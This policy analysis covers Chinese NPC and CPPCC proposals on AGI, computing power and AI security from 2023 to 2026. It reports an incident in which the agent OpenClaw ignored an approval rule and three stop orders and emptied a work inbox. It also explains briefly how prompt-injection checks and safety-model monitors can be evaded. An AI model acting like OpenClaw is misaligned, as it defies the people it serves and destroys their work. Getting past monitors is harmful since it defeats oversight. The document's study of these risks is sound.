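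He wanted a national data platform that would combine public records, electronic books, audio and video, industry data and open internet sources, with the government helping to settle copyright questions. National laboratories, the state's "open innovation platforms" for AI and leading companies would compete for assignments and then get low-cost priority access to the data. iFlytek qualified in more than one of these categories. In 2017 the science ministry had made it one of the first four companies to run an open innovation platform, and its platform was for speech.

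His request on evaluation was more original. Liu complained that developers tuned their models to climb the rankings and that commercial testers with no authority were disrupting the market. He wanted national institutions and leading firms to publish trusted standards and test models regularly, so that a bank or hospital could tell which one to buy. The complaint was fair, and benchmark scores are still a poor guide for buyers. Yet the leading firms would again have included his own company, iFlytek, which would have helped write the tests for its own product. According to MERICS, the government had already chosen iFlytek, Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile and Alibaba in July 2023 to help develop national standards for large models under the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

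Liu called for basic research into how new abilities emerge in large models, reliable training and inference, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and systems that learn by themselves. He also included brain science and quantum computing, and wanted researchers in chemistry, medicine and other sciences to learn to use AI. He asked for new ways to train top AI scientists, the use of large models in teaching at every level, and research into which skills people will need.

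Liu's plan is more conventional than its title suggests. Its measures concern large models and the industries that would use them, and China Daily described AGI as a versatile AI that can write essays, check programs for bugs and make business plans, which ChatGPT could already do. Yu is right that Liu stood out in 2024 for wanting to compete with the Americans on the most advanced models, when most deputies and members preferred to talk about applications. It is much less clear that he was asking the state to build a machine that matches people in every kind of task. He mostly wanted China to surpass GPT-4 and then GPT-5 with models of the same kind, whereas Zhu had proposed looking for a different kind of AI.

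### The place of safety in Liu's plan

China Trade News lists five of Liu's measures by number and describes them at length. It gives law and ethics one clause each in a closing paragraph. Liu asks the authorities to draft and deliberate AGI-related laws faster, and to fund "soft" research projects, which usually means policy studies, on the ethical and human questions that AGI raises. He doesn't say what the laws should require. The word 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", doesn't appear in the newspaper's account of his proposals.

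Two of the research topics could still have helped with safety. Research into why models acquire unexpected abilities could help because some of those abilities might be dangerous, and reliable training might make a model's behaviour easier to predict. But Liu presented both as routes to technical breakthroughs, and nothing in the account suggests that he was thinking about loss of control. His evaluation standards were meant to show which models performed best, and the account mentions no tests for dangerous behaviour.

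The 2017 plan went further on this point. Its targets for 2025 included a first set of AI laws and ethical norms, and the capacity to assess and control AI's 安全 risks. At least as the press described it, Liu's proposed successor plan covered safety in less depth than the 2017 plan, which was written five years before ChatGPT. The most likely explanation is that he saw safety as other people's responsibility. A company trying to catch up also has little reason to ask for rules that would slow it down.

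### His forecast

In March 2024 Liu estimated that iFlytek's Spark could match the best version of GPT-4 within six months. He expected the release of GPT-5 to widen the gap again, to more than a year. But he thought China could roughly catch up within one to two years if it organised its computing power, data and training well.

Liu's six-month forecast to reporters in March was fairly safe, since it added a couple of months to an existing company target. He had already set GPT-4's level as a target for 2024 in August 2023, according to Pandaily's *Large-scale Models Will Benchmark Against GPT-4 in the Next Year* (2023). In the company's own tests in January 2024, Spark outperformed GPT-4 Turbo in language understanding and mathematics, and reached 96 per cent of its level in programming and 91 per cent of GPT-4's level in understanding images and other media. TechNode (2024) reported that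 Liu told employees in February to expect parity in the first half of the year.

iFlytek announced Spark 4.0 on 27 June 2024. The company said that it beat GPT-4 Turbo in five areas and trailed in programming and in handling images and other media, according to TechNode (2024). Liu had more or less kept his promise, with the reservation that his own company did the marking, which was exactly the practice he had asked the state to replace. OpenAI had also moved on by then, having released GPT-4o in May.

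The longer forecast is harder to score because it depended on a national effort that Liu never got in the form he wanted. Judged by results alone, it looked good for a while. In January 2026, 22 months after he spoke, the best Chinese model was only 4 points behind the best American one on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, using a different measure, found that the gap had averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year before shrinking to 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. By early October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent.

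The American lead then widened again. 虎嗅's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December American companies held all of the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. This is partly because the test now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex multi-step tasks, both of which Chinese models do worse on. But the new test can't explain everything. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, describes a possible lag of up to nine months. The causes include export controls and an American crackdown on distillation, the training of one model on another's output.

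Liu was therefore roughly right that China could catch up in one to two years, but wrong if he thought it would stay level. He was also wrong about who would do it. Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek were among the Chinese developers that came close in 2026, while iFlytek hardly features in these comparisons.

### From an AGI plan to chips and health care

In March 2025 Liu narrowed his request to models trained on Chinese chips. Ma (2025) reports in *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* that Liu compared building an AI industry on foreign chips to putting up a skyscraper on somebody else's foundation. Liu asked for special funding for companies that make Chinese chips and companies that train large models on them. He also wanted state-owned companies to give priority to these models when buying AI.

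He told the same newspaper that Spark was the only publicly downloadable large model that had not been trained on Nvidia's chips. The claim depends on the words "publicly downloadable", because Huawei had also trained models on its own chips. If the claim was correct, Liu was asking the state to subsidise and favour in its purchasing a category that contained only Spark. Either way, officials would almost certainly have seen that Spark's developer would benefit first.

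iFlytek had a large commercial interest in the kind of purchasing rule Liu proposed. The company is partly state-owned and does much of its business with public bodies. In 2023 its digital-government work brought in about 1.3 billion yuan and its work for the justice system about 730 million. It needed the orders, because its underlying profit fell by more than 70 per cent that year. Its isolation from American suppliers made training harder, but such a rule would have made that isolation an advantage over every company still using Nvidia chips.

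None of this makes Liu's argument wrong. Washington did tighten its controls, and Ahmed's account of Chinese labs in November 2026 describes much the same dependence Liu warned about. A subsidy for training on domestic chips would also pay for the dull software work that makes such chips usable, which no single developer wants to fund for its rivals' benefit. The objection is that a purchasing preference takes effect before the domestic product is good enough, so ministries and state companies get worse models in the meantime. In the reported accounts, Liu never said how much worse a domestic model could be before the preference should lapse. An official who wanted the benefits without favouring iFlytek could have funded the software and left buyers free to choose.

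By March 2026, Liu's reported proposals no longer included the AGI plan. In China Securities Journal's *AI将成为全民智能助手* (2026), he asks for entry standards for AI family doctors and health assistants, with rules on accuracy, privacy and responsibility, and for AI services to become part of basic public health care. He also proposes a national project on AI and rare diseases, more AI in education, and simpler rules and computing subsidies for one-person companies. The list resembles the one from 2022, with better technology. It also fits the government's AI Plus initiative to use AI across the economy, which he praises in the interview.

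The health standards are the closest he came to asking for safety rules. They concern the quality of a medical product. iFlytek sells medical AI, so they might also keep out weaker competitors, but they would still protect patients. They are also more specific than anything on safety in his AGI plan.

Liu continued to promote domestic computing as a selling point. In October 2026 iFlytek released Spark-X2.6, an open model with 293 billion parameters, of which 30 billion are active at a time. Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model based on fully domestic computing* (2026) reports that the model runs on a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips. The same month, in China Daily's *Applications drive iFlytek's smart tech expansion* (2026), Liu offered iFlytek to foreign developers as a "second option", a more modest position than two and a half years earlier, when he wanted to fight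 on the main battlefield.

### Zhang Yunquan's "sovereign-level" model

Zhang Yunquan works at the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His 2024 proposal addressed the "battle of the hundred models", the rush of Chinese companies to build their own large models after ChatGPT. He said many of them started with foreign open-source models, repeated one another's low-level work and spread the country's computing power so thinly that nobody had enough for what he called a "sovereign-level" foundation model. He wanted the state to coordinate resources and form teams, as it had for Two Bombs, One Satellite, and warned that the window of opportunity was short.

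Zhang used Nvidia's definition of sovereign AI, which is a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had set out the idea at a summit in Dubai in February 2024, according to *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对* (张书言 and 陈志敏, 2026). Huang was encouraging governments to buy computing infrastructure, most of which would contain Nvidia's chips. Within weeks, Zhang was using the term to argue that China should stop depending on those chips.

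Global Times' *Political advisor proposes establishing national team to address China's supercomputing bottleneck* (2024) reports Zhang's case on chips. US restrictions limited Chinese designers' ability to get advanced chips made. Most AI developers also write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so Chinese chipmakers had to either build their own software from scratch or make their chips compatible with CUDA. Zhang thought compatibility would expose China to restrictions and legal claims in the long run. He proposed a national team of leading experts and the main AI chipmakers to develop chips, software and systems that could compete with Nvidia's best. The team would also set national standards and choose the best technical route.

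China had built some of the world's fastest supercomputers, and Zhang expected that experience to help. The proposal would have given his own field special research projects, and the AI chipmaker Cambricon grew out of his institute. There is no sign that he stood to gain personally, but his background would naturally lead him to see AI as a problem that supercomputing experts can solve.

Zhang also argued that existing policy was not enough. The government was already moving computing work from the crowded eastern provinces to the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. He objected that this mainly served ordinary data centres and cloud computing and would not help to train large models, according to South China Morning Post's *‘Two sessions’ 2024* (2024). Training a large model requires thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so spare capacity in twenty cities can't easily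 be combined for that purpose, though it may be enough for customers who each run a small job.

The weak part of the proposal is its reliance on a committee to choose the right model builders and the right chip design. In January 2025 DeepSeek, owned by a hedge fund, released a model close to the best American ones. A panel picking a national team in March 2024 would probably have chosen better-known organisations and might have taken computing power away from DeepSeek. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, sees the large number of strong Chinese developers as the country's main advantage. On that view, the duplication that Zhang called a waste was needed to find out which developers were good.

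Zhang adjusted his proposal in 2025. In *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势*, an interview with 马, 樊 and colleagues (2025), he praised DeepSeek for reaching an advanced level with little computing power, but said its success also exposed China's shortage of it. He compared the cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 100,000 Nvidia chips and a capacity of 200 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), with the largest single centre publicly reported in China, which had 10,000 chips and 6.6 exaflops. Zhang called this a difference of two orders of magnitude. The two capacities differ by a factor of about 30, or about 75 if one accepts his figures for how efficiently each country's centres train models.

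He now wanted the state to concentrate resources on the companies already ahead and help them build a world-leading "sovereign-level" model, open for others to use. Officials would refuse permission for any new AI computing centre that failed a test of its ability to train or run large models. The state would build large national clusters with Chinese chips and link smaller centres into a common pool, assigning each stage of training to the hardware that suited it. He also asked for research funds to improve the software tools and merge supercomputing with AI computing.

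This proposal was better than the one from 2024 because companies would first have to prove themselves in the market, but it left open who would decide which companies were leaders and how a newcomer could replace one. The shortage of computing power that worried him was real. 虎嗅 cites an estimate that OpenAI had more than 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek in late 2026. At that ratio, even if the state had pooled a dozen labs that each matched DeepSeek, they would have had less than a third of OpenAI's computing power. Coordination could reduce waste, but China also needed far more chips.

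### Kou Gang's shared network

Kou Gang, a CPPCC member and professor at the Southwestern University of Finance and Economics, noticed the same duplication a year before Zhang but drew a different conclusion. He said in March 2023 that large-model development had become a contest among a few institutions, which imitated and competed with one another more than they cooperated. He called this a waste of resources for basic research. Foreign companies had a near monopoly on the underlying hardware and software, and many foreign datasets were partly or wholly closed to users in China.

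Zhang wanted to reduce waste by backing fewer developers, while Kou wanted to enable more of them by helping start-ups break monopolies in the industry and by opening some government data to approved companies and universities. Kou thought access to computing power was as much of a problem as the amount available. Some regions had idle machines while others were short, and nobody could move work freely between provinces. The supercomputing centres also had different systems and rules, and small companies could not afford to use them.

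He proposed connecting supercomputers and AI computing centres by dedicated lines in one national network. A common scheduling system would send each job to a machine with spare capacity, and users would log in once and pay for what they used, as they do for electricity. The science and industry ministries would also start emergency research projects and fund good datasets with strict labelling standards.

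Such a network suits start-ups, researchers and companies that want to adapt an existing model. It is less useful for training a frontier model from scratch, for the reason Zhang later gave, unless some of its centres are very large. The two proposals are compatible up to a point, and Zhang's 2025 version included a shared pool of smaller centres. They conflict when chips are scarce, because chips reserved for a national champion are not available to start-ups that might overtake it.

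Kou also paid more attention to legal risk than Liu did. He mentioned leaks of personal data and trade secrets, false information and copyright infringement, which are all risks of products already in use. He asked for clear legal limits on generative AI and for platforms to monitor its content. Like Liu and Zhang, he did not raise loss of control in the reported proposals.

### What the state had already started

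Several of these requests were for things that the government was already doing.

| Request | Nearest state measure | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Public computing platform and national network (Liu and Kou, March 2023) | National Integrated Computing Power Network | Launched in 2021, before the requests |
| National data platform (Liu, 2023 and 2024) | National Data Administration | In preparation before Liu's first request; opened October 2023 |
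| Trusted standards for large models (Liu, March 2024) | Standards group with iFlytek; draft guide to AI standards | July 2023 and January 2024, before the request |
| Large national computing clusters (Zhang, March 2025) | Ultra-large clusters in the 2026 Government Work Report | March 2026, after the request |
| National AGI plan (Liu, March 2024) | None | Not issued by December 2026 |

The computing network is the clearest case. According to MERICS, the National Development and Reform Commission launched it in 2021 as part of a larger infrastructure programme. One component, the China Computing Net, joins AI centres and supercomputers and allocates their capacity like a public utility, which is very close to what Kou described two years later. The state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen leads that component with Huawei, and the laboratory's director, Gao Wen, is an NPC deputy. Kou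 did not give officials the idea, but he may still have been useful if he told them that users found the existing system fragmented and expensive.

The Communist Party's leaders had approved a government reorganisation before the March 2023 session opened, and the plan put to the NPC that month included the new National Data Administration. Liu's request for a training-data platform went beyond the creation of an agency. He repeated it in 2024, presumably because he did not think it had been met. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), from the industry ministry (MIIT), were open for public comment in the second half of January 2024, several weeks before he asked for standards. The ministry issued a final version later that year.

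Of the measures Zhang requested, only the large clusters came after his request. The 2026 Government Work Report lists ultra-large AI computing clusters and the joint planning of computing and electricity among its infrastructure projects, according to China Electronics News (2026). The draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which Gao discussed in China Securities Journal, proposes only to study the case for such clusters. Zhang had asked for something similar a year before, but nothing links the decision to his proposal. Server vendors had also asked for such clusters, and officials could read about xAI's cluster themselves.

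By March 2026 China had 42 clusters of 10,000 chips, according to the deputy from China Mobile. That is a great deal of computing power, but it is spread over 42 places, which is the kind of dispersal Zhang had complained about. Meanwhile, the government was giving state-owned companies a larger role. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the official who oversees centrally owned companies told them to become key providers of AI computing. This brings in more state money but doesn't settle which developers should get the chips.

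The central government never issued a stand-alone AGI plan. The AI Plus initiative became its main AI policy instead, and the 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AGI only as part of a much wider programme. Lower levels of government were more willing to act on AGI. Guangdong province published 22 measures on it in November 2023, four months before Liu asked for a national plan, and aimed to have more AI computing power than any other province.

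## Safety proposals by two security company founders, Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong

The people who asked for national AGI programmes said little in their proposals about AI escaping human control. Zhou Hongyi raised the subject in March 2024, when he listed the controllability of strong AI among the dangers of large models, and Qi Xiangdong raised it in March 2026. Both are CPPCC members who sell cybersecurity. They have talked about AI and 安全 (safety or security) at every session since ChatGPT appeared, so their proposals are a good record of how such requests have changed and how far a proposer's business shapes them.

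Zhou and Qi together built up Qihoo 360, now usually called 360, from 2005, and Zhou still heads it. Qi founded Qi-Anxin in 2014, according to China Daily's *AI pioneer proposes enhanced data security measures* (2025).

Zhou and Qi use 安全 for at least four dangers in their proposals. In a cyberattack, people break into computers with AI's help or by attacking an AI system. Harmful content includes fraud, fakes and anything the state forbids. Unreliability means that a model makes unintended errors, such as "hallucinating" a falsehood and presenting it as fact. Loss of control means that an AI acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. A remedy for one danger may do nothing for another. For example, a filter that blocks fraudulent emails won't stop an agent from deleting files.

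### Zhou Hongyi, 2023 to 2026

Zhou's first AI proposal after ChatGPT was about how China could catch up. Shortly before the 2023 session, he told China Securities Journal that OpenAI had concentrated on research while Microsoft supplied the engineering and product sense. He wanted China to copy this arrangement by pairing a large technology company, which he didn't name, with a leading research institute. The institute would develop the model, the company would turn it into something people wanted to use, and users' feedback would help improve it. He also asked the state to give long-term support to several national open-source model projects.

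Zhou's security proposal that year was that cities pool their data, experts, analysis and capabilities, and that local governments write shared security service centres into their development plans. 360 had found that many organisations bought security equipment and then had no money to run it. In the same interview, Zhou described a service of this kind that 360 had already built and said such centres would enlarge the market. Some of his later requests also start from a real problem in 360's work and ask for a public programme that would buy what 360 makes.

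In 2024 the security of large models became a separate proposal, alongside others on public security services and industrial uses of AI, according to China Daily's *Biz leaders offer thoughts on China's future at two sessions* (2024). Zhou divided the dangers into three layers, which Yu translates as technical, content and human security. Technical security covers the model and the systems around it, including networks, data and generated content. Content security covers people misusing models or using them maliciously. Human security is about whether people can keep control of a strong AI as its abilities grow.

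Yu reads the human layer as a warning about an existential threat to humanity. China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024) gives "ethics" instead, with deepfake fraud and sabotage of a country's political and security systems as examples. Zhou's reported words support a reading between these two. He was worried about controllability, but he doesn't explain in either account how people might lose control or what would happen next.

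Zhou asked the state to write security standards for large models and to evaluate models against them. In such an evaluation, testers put questions and attacks to a model, count the failures, and send it back to the developer if there are too many. This is a sensible way to find a model that will write phishing emails or reveal personal data. It is less reliable for loss of control because, as with Zhu Songchun's cage, a model that behaves well under limits may not do so once they are lifted. Testers would also have to look for particular behaviour, such as evading monitoring or copying itself. Zhou said the evaluations were meant to prevent people from misusing or exploiting models, so he offered no separate remedy for the human layer.

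Zhou also wanted developers to build security into their models from the start, because he thought that adding separate security modules afterwards no longer worked. An external module checks a model's inputs and outputs and blocks anything suspicious, but an attacker who finds wording that the module misses faces no other defence. A developer can add further defences by cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests and limiting its access to other software. This was good advice, and it didn't obviously favour 360. Zhou also suggested that the government and state-owned enterprises work with companies that have "AI + security" capabilities, a request that Yu calls perhaps self-serving.

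In the same proposal, Zhou called the development of large models a contest of national destiny. He pointed out that OpenAI had removed a ban on military use after the US Department of Defense increased its cooperation with the company, and he concluded that China must plan to lead. A country that believes its fate depends on a race has a strong reason to cut safety tests short. Zhou probably saw no conflict between racing and safety, since most of the security he had in mind was protection against attackers, which hardly slows model training. In an interview that summer with China Daily (2024), he named two major challenges, the weaknesses of large models themselves and criminals who use AI to write attack software and build phishing sites, but did not include controllability.

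In 2025 he asked for lighter regulation. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that he wanted regulators to tolerate a moderate amount of hallucination and let companies correct ordinary mistakes, so that more would dare to compete as DeepSeek had done. He argued that accuracy shouldn't come at the expense of creativity. This has a technical basis, because a language model writes by choosing likely continuations, and the freedom that lets it produce an original story also lets it invent a court case. Developers can reduce such errors by making the model consult documents or decline to answer, but a regulator who punished every falsehood would push them towards very cautious products.

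The argument is much weaker for a model that recommends a dose of medicine. Zhou's phrase "general mistakes" would allow stricter treatment of serious errors, but the report doesn't say which errors he would treat as serious. A regulator would also need a way to tell an honest error from a careless release. This request is the only one of his reported requests on 安全 that would have the state do less. 360 stood to benefit from it as a developer of large models rather than as a security company.

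His other 2025 proposal was to use dedicated safety models to monitor general ones. A safety model learns from examples of attacks and forbidden content, then checks each request before it reaches the main model and each answer before it reaches the user. Unlike a list of banned words, it can recognise a harmful request in unfamiliar wording. But it can also make mistakes, and an attacker may find a way to fool both models at once. Unless developers build it into the system from the beginning, it is also the kind of external module that Zhou had dismissed a year earlier.

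By March 2026 Zhou was worried about "hacker agents". An AI agent carries out tasks with software tools rather than only answering questions. A hacker agent looks for weaknesses in a network, tries them and moves on without waiting for a person. Zhou said this had turned cyber warfare from a fight between people into an unequal fight between people and machines, according to China Daily's *Framework for AI expansion mooted* (2026). He proposed using "AI to govern AI", with the state supporting companies that have both security and AI skills to develop agents that deal with vulnerabilities and trace attacks to their source. These agents would be used first in critical information infrastructure and the industrial internet, the networks that connect factory machines.

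This could work quite well against attacks on ordinary software, because defenders can inspect their own code and run a security agent on it before an attacker does. In a power station or chemical plant, though, installing a repair may mean stopping production, so an agent that finds a hundred weaknesses in an afternoon may leave the engineers with months of work. Security agents also need wide access, which makes them attractive targets. Zhou did acknowledge that AI systems bring new risks.

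Despite its name, "AI to govern AI" has little to do with loss of control, because a hacker agent that follows a criminal's instructions is still under the criminal's control.

Much of Zhou's 2026 programme was about using more AI. His "six forces model" of the industry lists security alongside electricity, computing power, intelligence, talent and productivity. He wanted public platforms where small companies could build agents cheaply. Lv and Zhu's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power* covers his request on inference, which means running a trained model. Agents use a lot of inference because they call on a model many times in a single task. Zhou asked for clusters of inference computers near industrial areas to cut delays, a national system to share their capacity, and Chinese chips designed for the work. He was asking the state to help create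 what he called an era of billions of agents and to pay for protection against harmful agents.

### Qi Xiangdong, 2023 to 2026

Qi brought five proposals to the 2023 session, none with AI in its title. Three dealt with private companies, and one of these proposals asked for accounting rules that would let firms spread research costs over later years. The other two covered data security and a target of "zero accidents" in cybersecurity. Qi discussed AI when China Securities Journal asked him about ChatGPT, saying it would greatly raise productivity, including for hackers. He recommended that the main technology companies spend at least a tenth of their revenue on research every year, and said Qi-Anxin was training its own ChatGPT-like model for security work.

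A year later Qi had a full proposal on "AI + security", which 奇安信 (2024), the March issue of Qi-Anxin's house magazine, gives at length. He named three dangers. First, AI worsens existing threats such as data leaks, phishing and deepfake fraud. Second, it shifts the balance between attack and defence, because people who can't write code can now become hackers while professional groups improve their methods. Third, it can help autonomous weapons identify and attack targets, and can make it harder to tell who sent them. Of the three, this comes closest to a machine acting by itself, but Qi was describing weapons that serve the state that launches them.

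His remedies were a kind of industrial policy. On the supply side, leading companies in each industry would partner with security firms to develop products that detect threats and find vulnerabilities, and improve them in real use. To create demand, the government would support "AI + security" as it had supported electric cars, with a special fund, cheap loans and research projects for developers, rewards for the first to achieve a breakthrough, and subsidies for customers. Companies and universities would train specialists together.

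The electric car comparison is flawed because a driver soon notices if a car doesn't work, whereas a company that goes a year without a serious attack can't easily tell whether it bought good software or was lucky. A subsidy might therefore reward companies for buying security software whether or not it protects them. Qi made a similar complaint at a conference in June 2026, when he said that Chinese organisations tend to treat compliance with the rules as sufficient and are poor at resisting real attacks, according to Huanqiu's *BCS 2026* (2026). One solution would be to pay the subsidy only after independent testers had tried to break in.

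In early 2025 Qi-Anxin detected many attacks on the newly famous DeepSeek during the Spring Festival. Zhu Yanran (2025), in *Experts Hail 'AI Plus' Potential, Call for Clearer Policies*, reports that Qi proposed a firewall for large models that year, with controls on both input and output. The input check looks for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a question or document so that the model obeys them instead of its operator. It can also stop an employee from pasting in secret material. The output check looks for private data and forbidden content before the answer is sent. As with Zhou's safety models, clever wording can get past such checks. They also cover only what passes through them, so they are of limited use against an agent that does its damage by running commands elsewhere.

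He also asked for regulatory sandboxes in critical areas such as government affairs. In a sandbox, an organisation tests a new system under supervision and on a limited scale before anyone relies on it. A city might let a model draft replies to residents for six months while officials check every letter. Sandboxes mainly address unreliability and data leaks, and they are probably the most useful of Qi's ideas for a ministry that doesn't yet know what could go wrong. They would also reveal some control problems, provided the model had the same permissions in the trial as it would have later.

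Qi's March 2026 proposal was on upgrading network security for AI. In an article under his own name on Huanqiu, the website of Global Times, he said that existing defences could not adequately supervise AI applications from end to end, protect digital assets, manage identity and permissions, or counter new threats. He went further than in his earlier warnings, saying that the new risks came from AI becoming "superhuman" (超人化), and gave a recent accident as an example. A safety director at the American company Meta had let OpenClaw, an AI agent, clean up an email inbox. According to Qi, the agent ignored an instruction to do nothing without approval, continued despite three orders to stop, and emptied the inbox of work emails.

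AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) summarises his position as a warning that AI with "superhuman" capabilities and permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. The word "permissions" matters because the OpenClaw incident involved an unreliable program with too much access, not an agent that outwitted anyone. An agent can do a great deal of harm this way long before it is superhuman, which is a good reason to take the problem seriously now. But the incident is poor evidence about the goals or behaviour of a much more capable system.

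It does make a good case for Qi's request on identity and permissions. Each agent would have its own identity and a short list of permitted actions, which separate software would enforce. If deleting an email requires a person's approval, the agent can't delete it without that approval, even if it forgets or ignores its instructions. Of the two founders' proposed remedies, this one does the most to address loss of control. It would be less dependable against an agent that can find holes in the enforcing software, and Zhou's warning about hacker agents implies that such skills are spreading.

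Qi told China Electronics News during the same session that AI needed "guardrails" from the outset. He said developers should build security into every stage of an AI application's life, rules should set clear limits and assign responsibility, and defenders should use AI to counter AI attacks. He focused particularly on robots and other embodied AI. Attackers could corrupt the data on which a robot bases its decisions, break into the software and cloud services that move its limbs, or hijack its signal from nearby. He recommended protection designed specifically for such machines, along with better data security and the ability to detect and block attacks in real time. His account is useful for understanding how somebody could turn a robot into a weapon. Outsiders cause the harm in every case except the model's own hallucinations, which he says can also confuse a robot.

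### Zong Qiang on AI fraud

In 2026, Zong Qiang, an NPC deputy from the state-owned operator China Telecom, joined the two founders in calling for AI in cyber defence. According to AI Safety in China, Zong warned that AI-generated malicious code and real-time voice deepfakes were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100 per cent. The newsletter gives no basis for the figure, which can't be true of fraud in general, since many people hang up. It may refer to tests or to a few carefully prepared attacks.

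Telephone companies are well placed to act on this danger. Their software could look for signs of a synthetic voice or an unusual pattern of calls and warn customers before they transfer any money. However, detecting synthetic voices would require analysing what people say on the phone, and a mistaken warning could block a genuine call from a relative. Zong also asked for dedicated legislation, which could define when such monitoring is lawful, but the summary does not include details of what the law should contain. Deepfakes were already a popular subject a year earlier, when Fu Jing of the Finance Associated Press counted nearly ten deputies and members with suggestions on AI fakes and fraud.

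### Which dangers, and whose products

The reported requests mostly concern cyberattack and harmful content. Only one has much bearing on loss of control.

| Request | Main danger it addresses | Matching product or interest |
|---|---|---|
| City security centres (Zhou, 2023) | Cyberattack | 360's city security service |
| Standards and evaluations (Zhou, 2024) | Misuse and harmful content | Testing services, which Qi-Anxin sold |
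| Subsidies for "AI + security" (Qi, 2024) | Cyberattack and fraud | Qi-Anxin's AI security products |
| Tolerance of hallucinations (Zhou, 2025) | Unreliability, by accepting some of it | 360's own large models |
| Dedicated safety models (Zhou, 2025) | Harmful content, attacks on models | 360's security models |
| Firewall for large models (Qi, 2025) | Harmful content, attacks on models | Qi-Anxin's "large model guard" |
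| Regulatory sandbox (Qi, 2025) | Unreliability and data leaks | No obvious product |
| Security agents (Zhou, 2026) | Cyberattack | 360's security software |
| Upgraded network security (Qi, 2026) | Cyberattack, and partly loss of control | Qi-Anxin's protection for agents |
| AI in cyber defence and a law (Zong, 2026) | Fraud and cyberattack | China Telecom's network |

Zhou included loss of control over AI as one of three layers in a single proposal, and it doesn't appear in the accounts of his 2023, 2025 and 2026 requests. Qi raised it late in the period, in about a paragraph of an article that also discusses the smart economy, new jobs in security and the spirit of entrepreneurship. Both men's remarks on the subject were brief, which matters when citing either of them as evidence of concern about uncontrollable AI. Cyberattacks feature in Qi's remarks every year and in most of Zhou's.

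Qi had a commercial interest in his proposal, which would have subsidised both the makers and the buyers of AI security products. His company, Qi-Anxin, released a package of such products on 1 March 2024, three days before the CPPCC session opened. It included a framework, a testing tool and a service that checks large models for 17 kinds of weakness, from prompt injection to hallucination. On 20 March, after the session, the company put a new version of its "security robot" on general sale. The software sorts security alerts more than 60 times faster than people, by the company's own measure. The magazine prints the proposal and the launches together under the heading "AI + security", and its editor tells readers that now is the time to plan their investment.

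The firewall Qi recommended to the state matches a Qi-Anxin product even more closely. The company had introduced its large model guard two years earlier, in 2023, and the 2024 package improved the guard's ability to block malicious access and prevent leaks.

He talks openly about the market. In June 2026 he told the Beijing Cybersecurity Conference that cybersecurity was a foundational industry whose market grows with the use of digital technology (Li, 2026, *AI Era Unleashes New Cybersecurity Imperatives*). The same month he named three areas in which AI was creating a surge of demand, and called the full range of AI security a golden source of growth. Growth would help Qi-Anxin, which in 2022 made a profit of only 55 million yuan on revenue of 6.6 billion, after a loss the year before.

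His favourite statistic should be read with caution for the same reason. In 2023 he said that cybersecurity took up 16.57 per cent of the IT budget of American civilian agencies and about 3 per cent in China. In 2026 he said that the Chinese share had been below 2 per cent for many years. The two Chinese figures conflict unless they measure different things. Either is far below the American figure, but that doesn't prove that spending more would improve security much.

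The usual reply to the charge of self-interest, and a fair one, is that people who deal with attacks every day know most about them, and nearly all of these people work for companies that sell protection. Qi could report the attacks on DeepSeek because his company was watching for them. Expertise was presumably also part of why both men were given seats in the CPPCC, and it has brought Zhou other positions. In November 2024 he became a chair of the World Internet Conference's new AI committee, whose work includes standards and international governance. *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* (任 and 杨, 2024) notes that he was the only entrepreneur elected chair. People without products to sell have made similar requests. Miao Wei, a former industry minister who sits on the CPPCC's Standing Committee, called in 2026 for a sandbox for AI products and regular AI emergency drills.

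Qi does less well on a harder test, which is whether a founder also proposes good remedies that his company couldn't sell. Qi-Anxin's 2024 AI security report, which fills much of the same magazine, suggests that regulators assess some AI research for risk before publication and consider delaying or withholding the results. It also recommends tracking where AI hardware, software and data go. These measures could reduce several kinds of danger but would bring Qi-Anxin little business. None of them appears in the magazine's account of Qi's proposal, in which he asks for joint development, subsidies and training.

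A private businessman may also have been reluctant to ask for restrictions on AI research in March 2024, when the premier had just announced the AI Plus initiative. Still, both founders ask for specific measures against dangers for which there is a matching product, and mostly just warn about the rest. The dangers they describe are real, but an official who relied on the two founders to set priorities would spend a great deal on defence against hackers and very little on finding out whether advanced models stay under control.

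### The official standards, by date

Zhou asked for standards just as the state was finishing some. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published its basic security requirements for generative AI services on 29 February 2024, four days before the CPPCC opened, though Qi-Anxin's magazine gives the date as 4 March, the opening day. Zhou almost certainly knew the requirements were coming, because a draft had been public since October 2023 and 360, like iFlytek, belonged to the government's standards group for large models. Asking for something the state is about to do carries no political risk, and the person who asked can later appear to have influenced the decision.

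AI Safety in China describes the thresholds that the requirements set for an official evaluation at the time. A developer must check at least 4,000 samples of training data, 96 per cent of which must comply. It must then test the model with at least 1,000 questions, using a list of 10,000 keywords to look for violations, and 90 per cent of the answers must pass. The developer can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, which creates a market for testing services like Qi-Anxin's.

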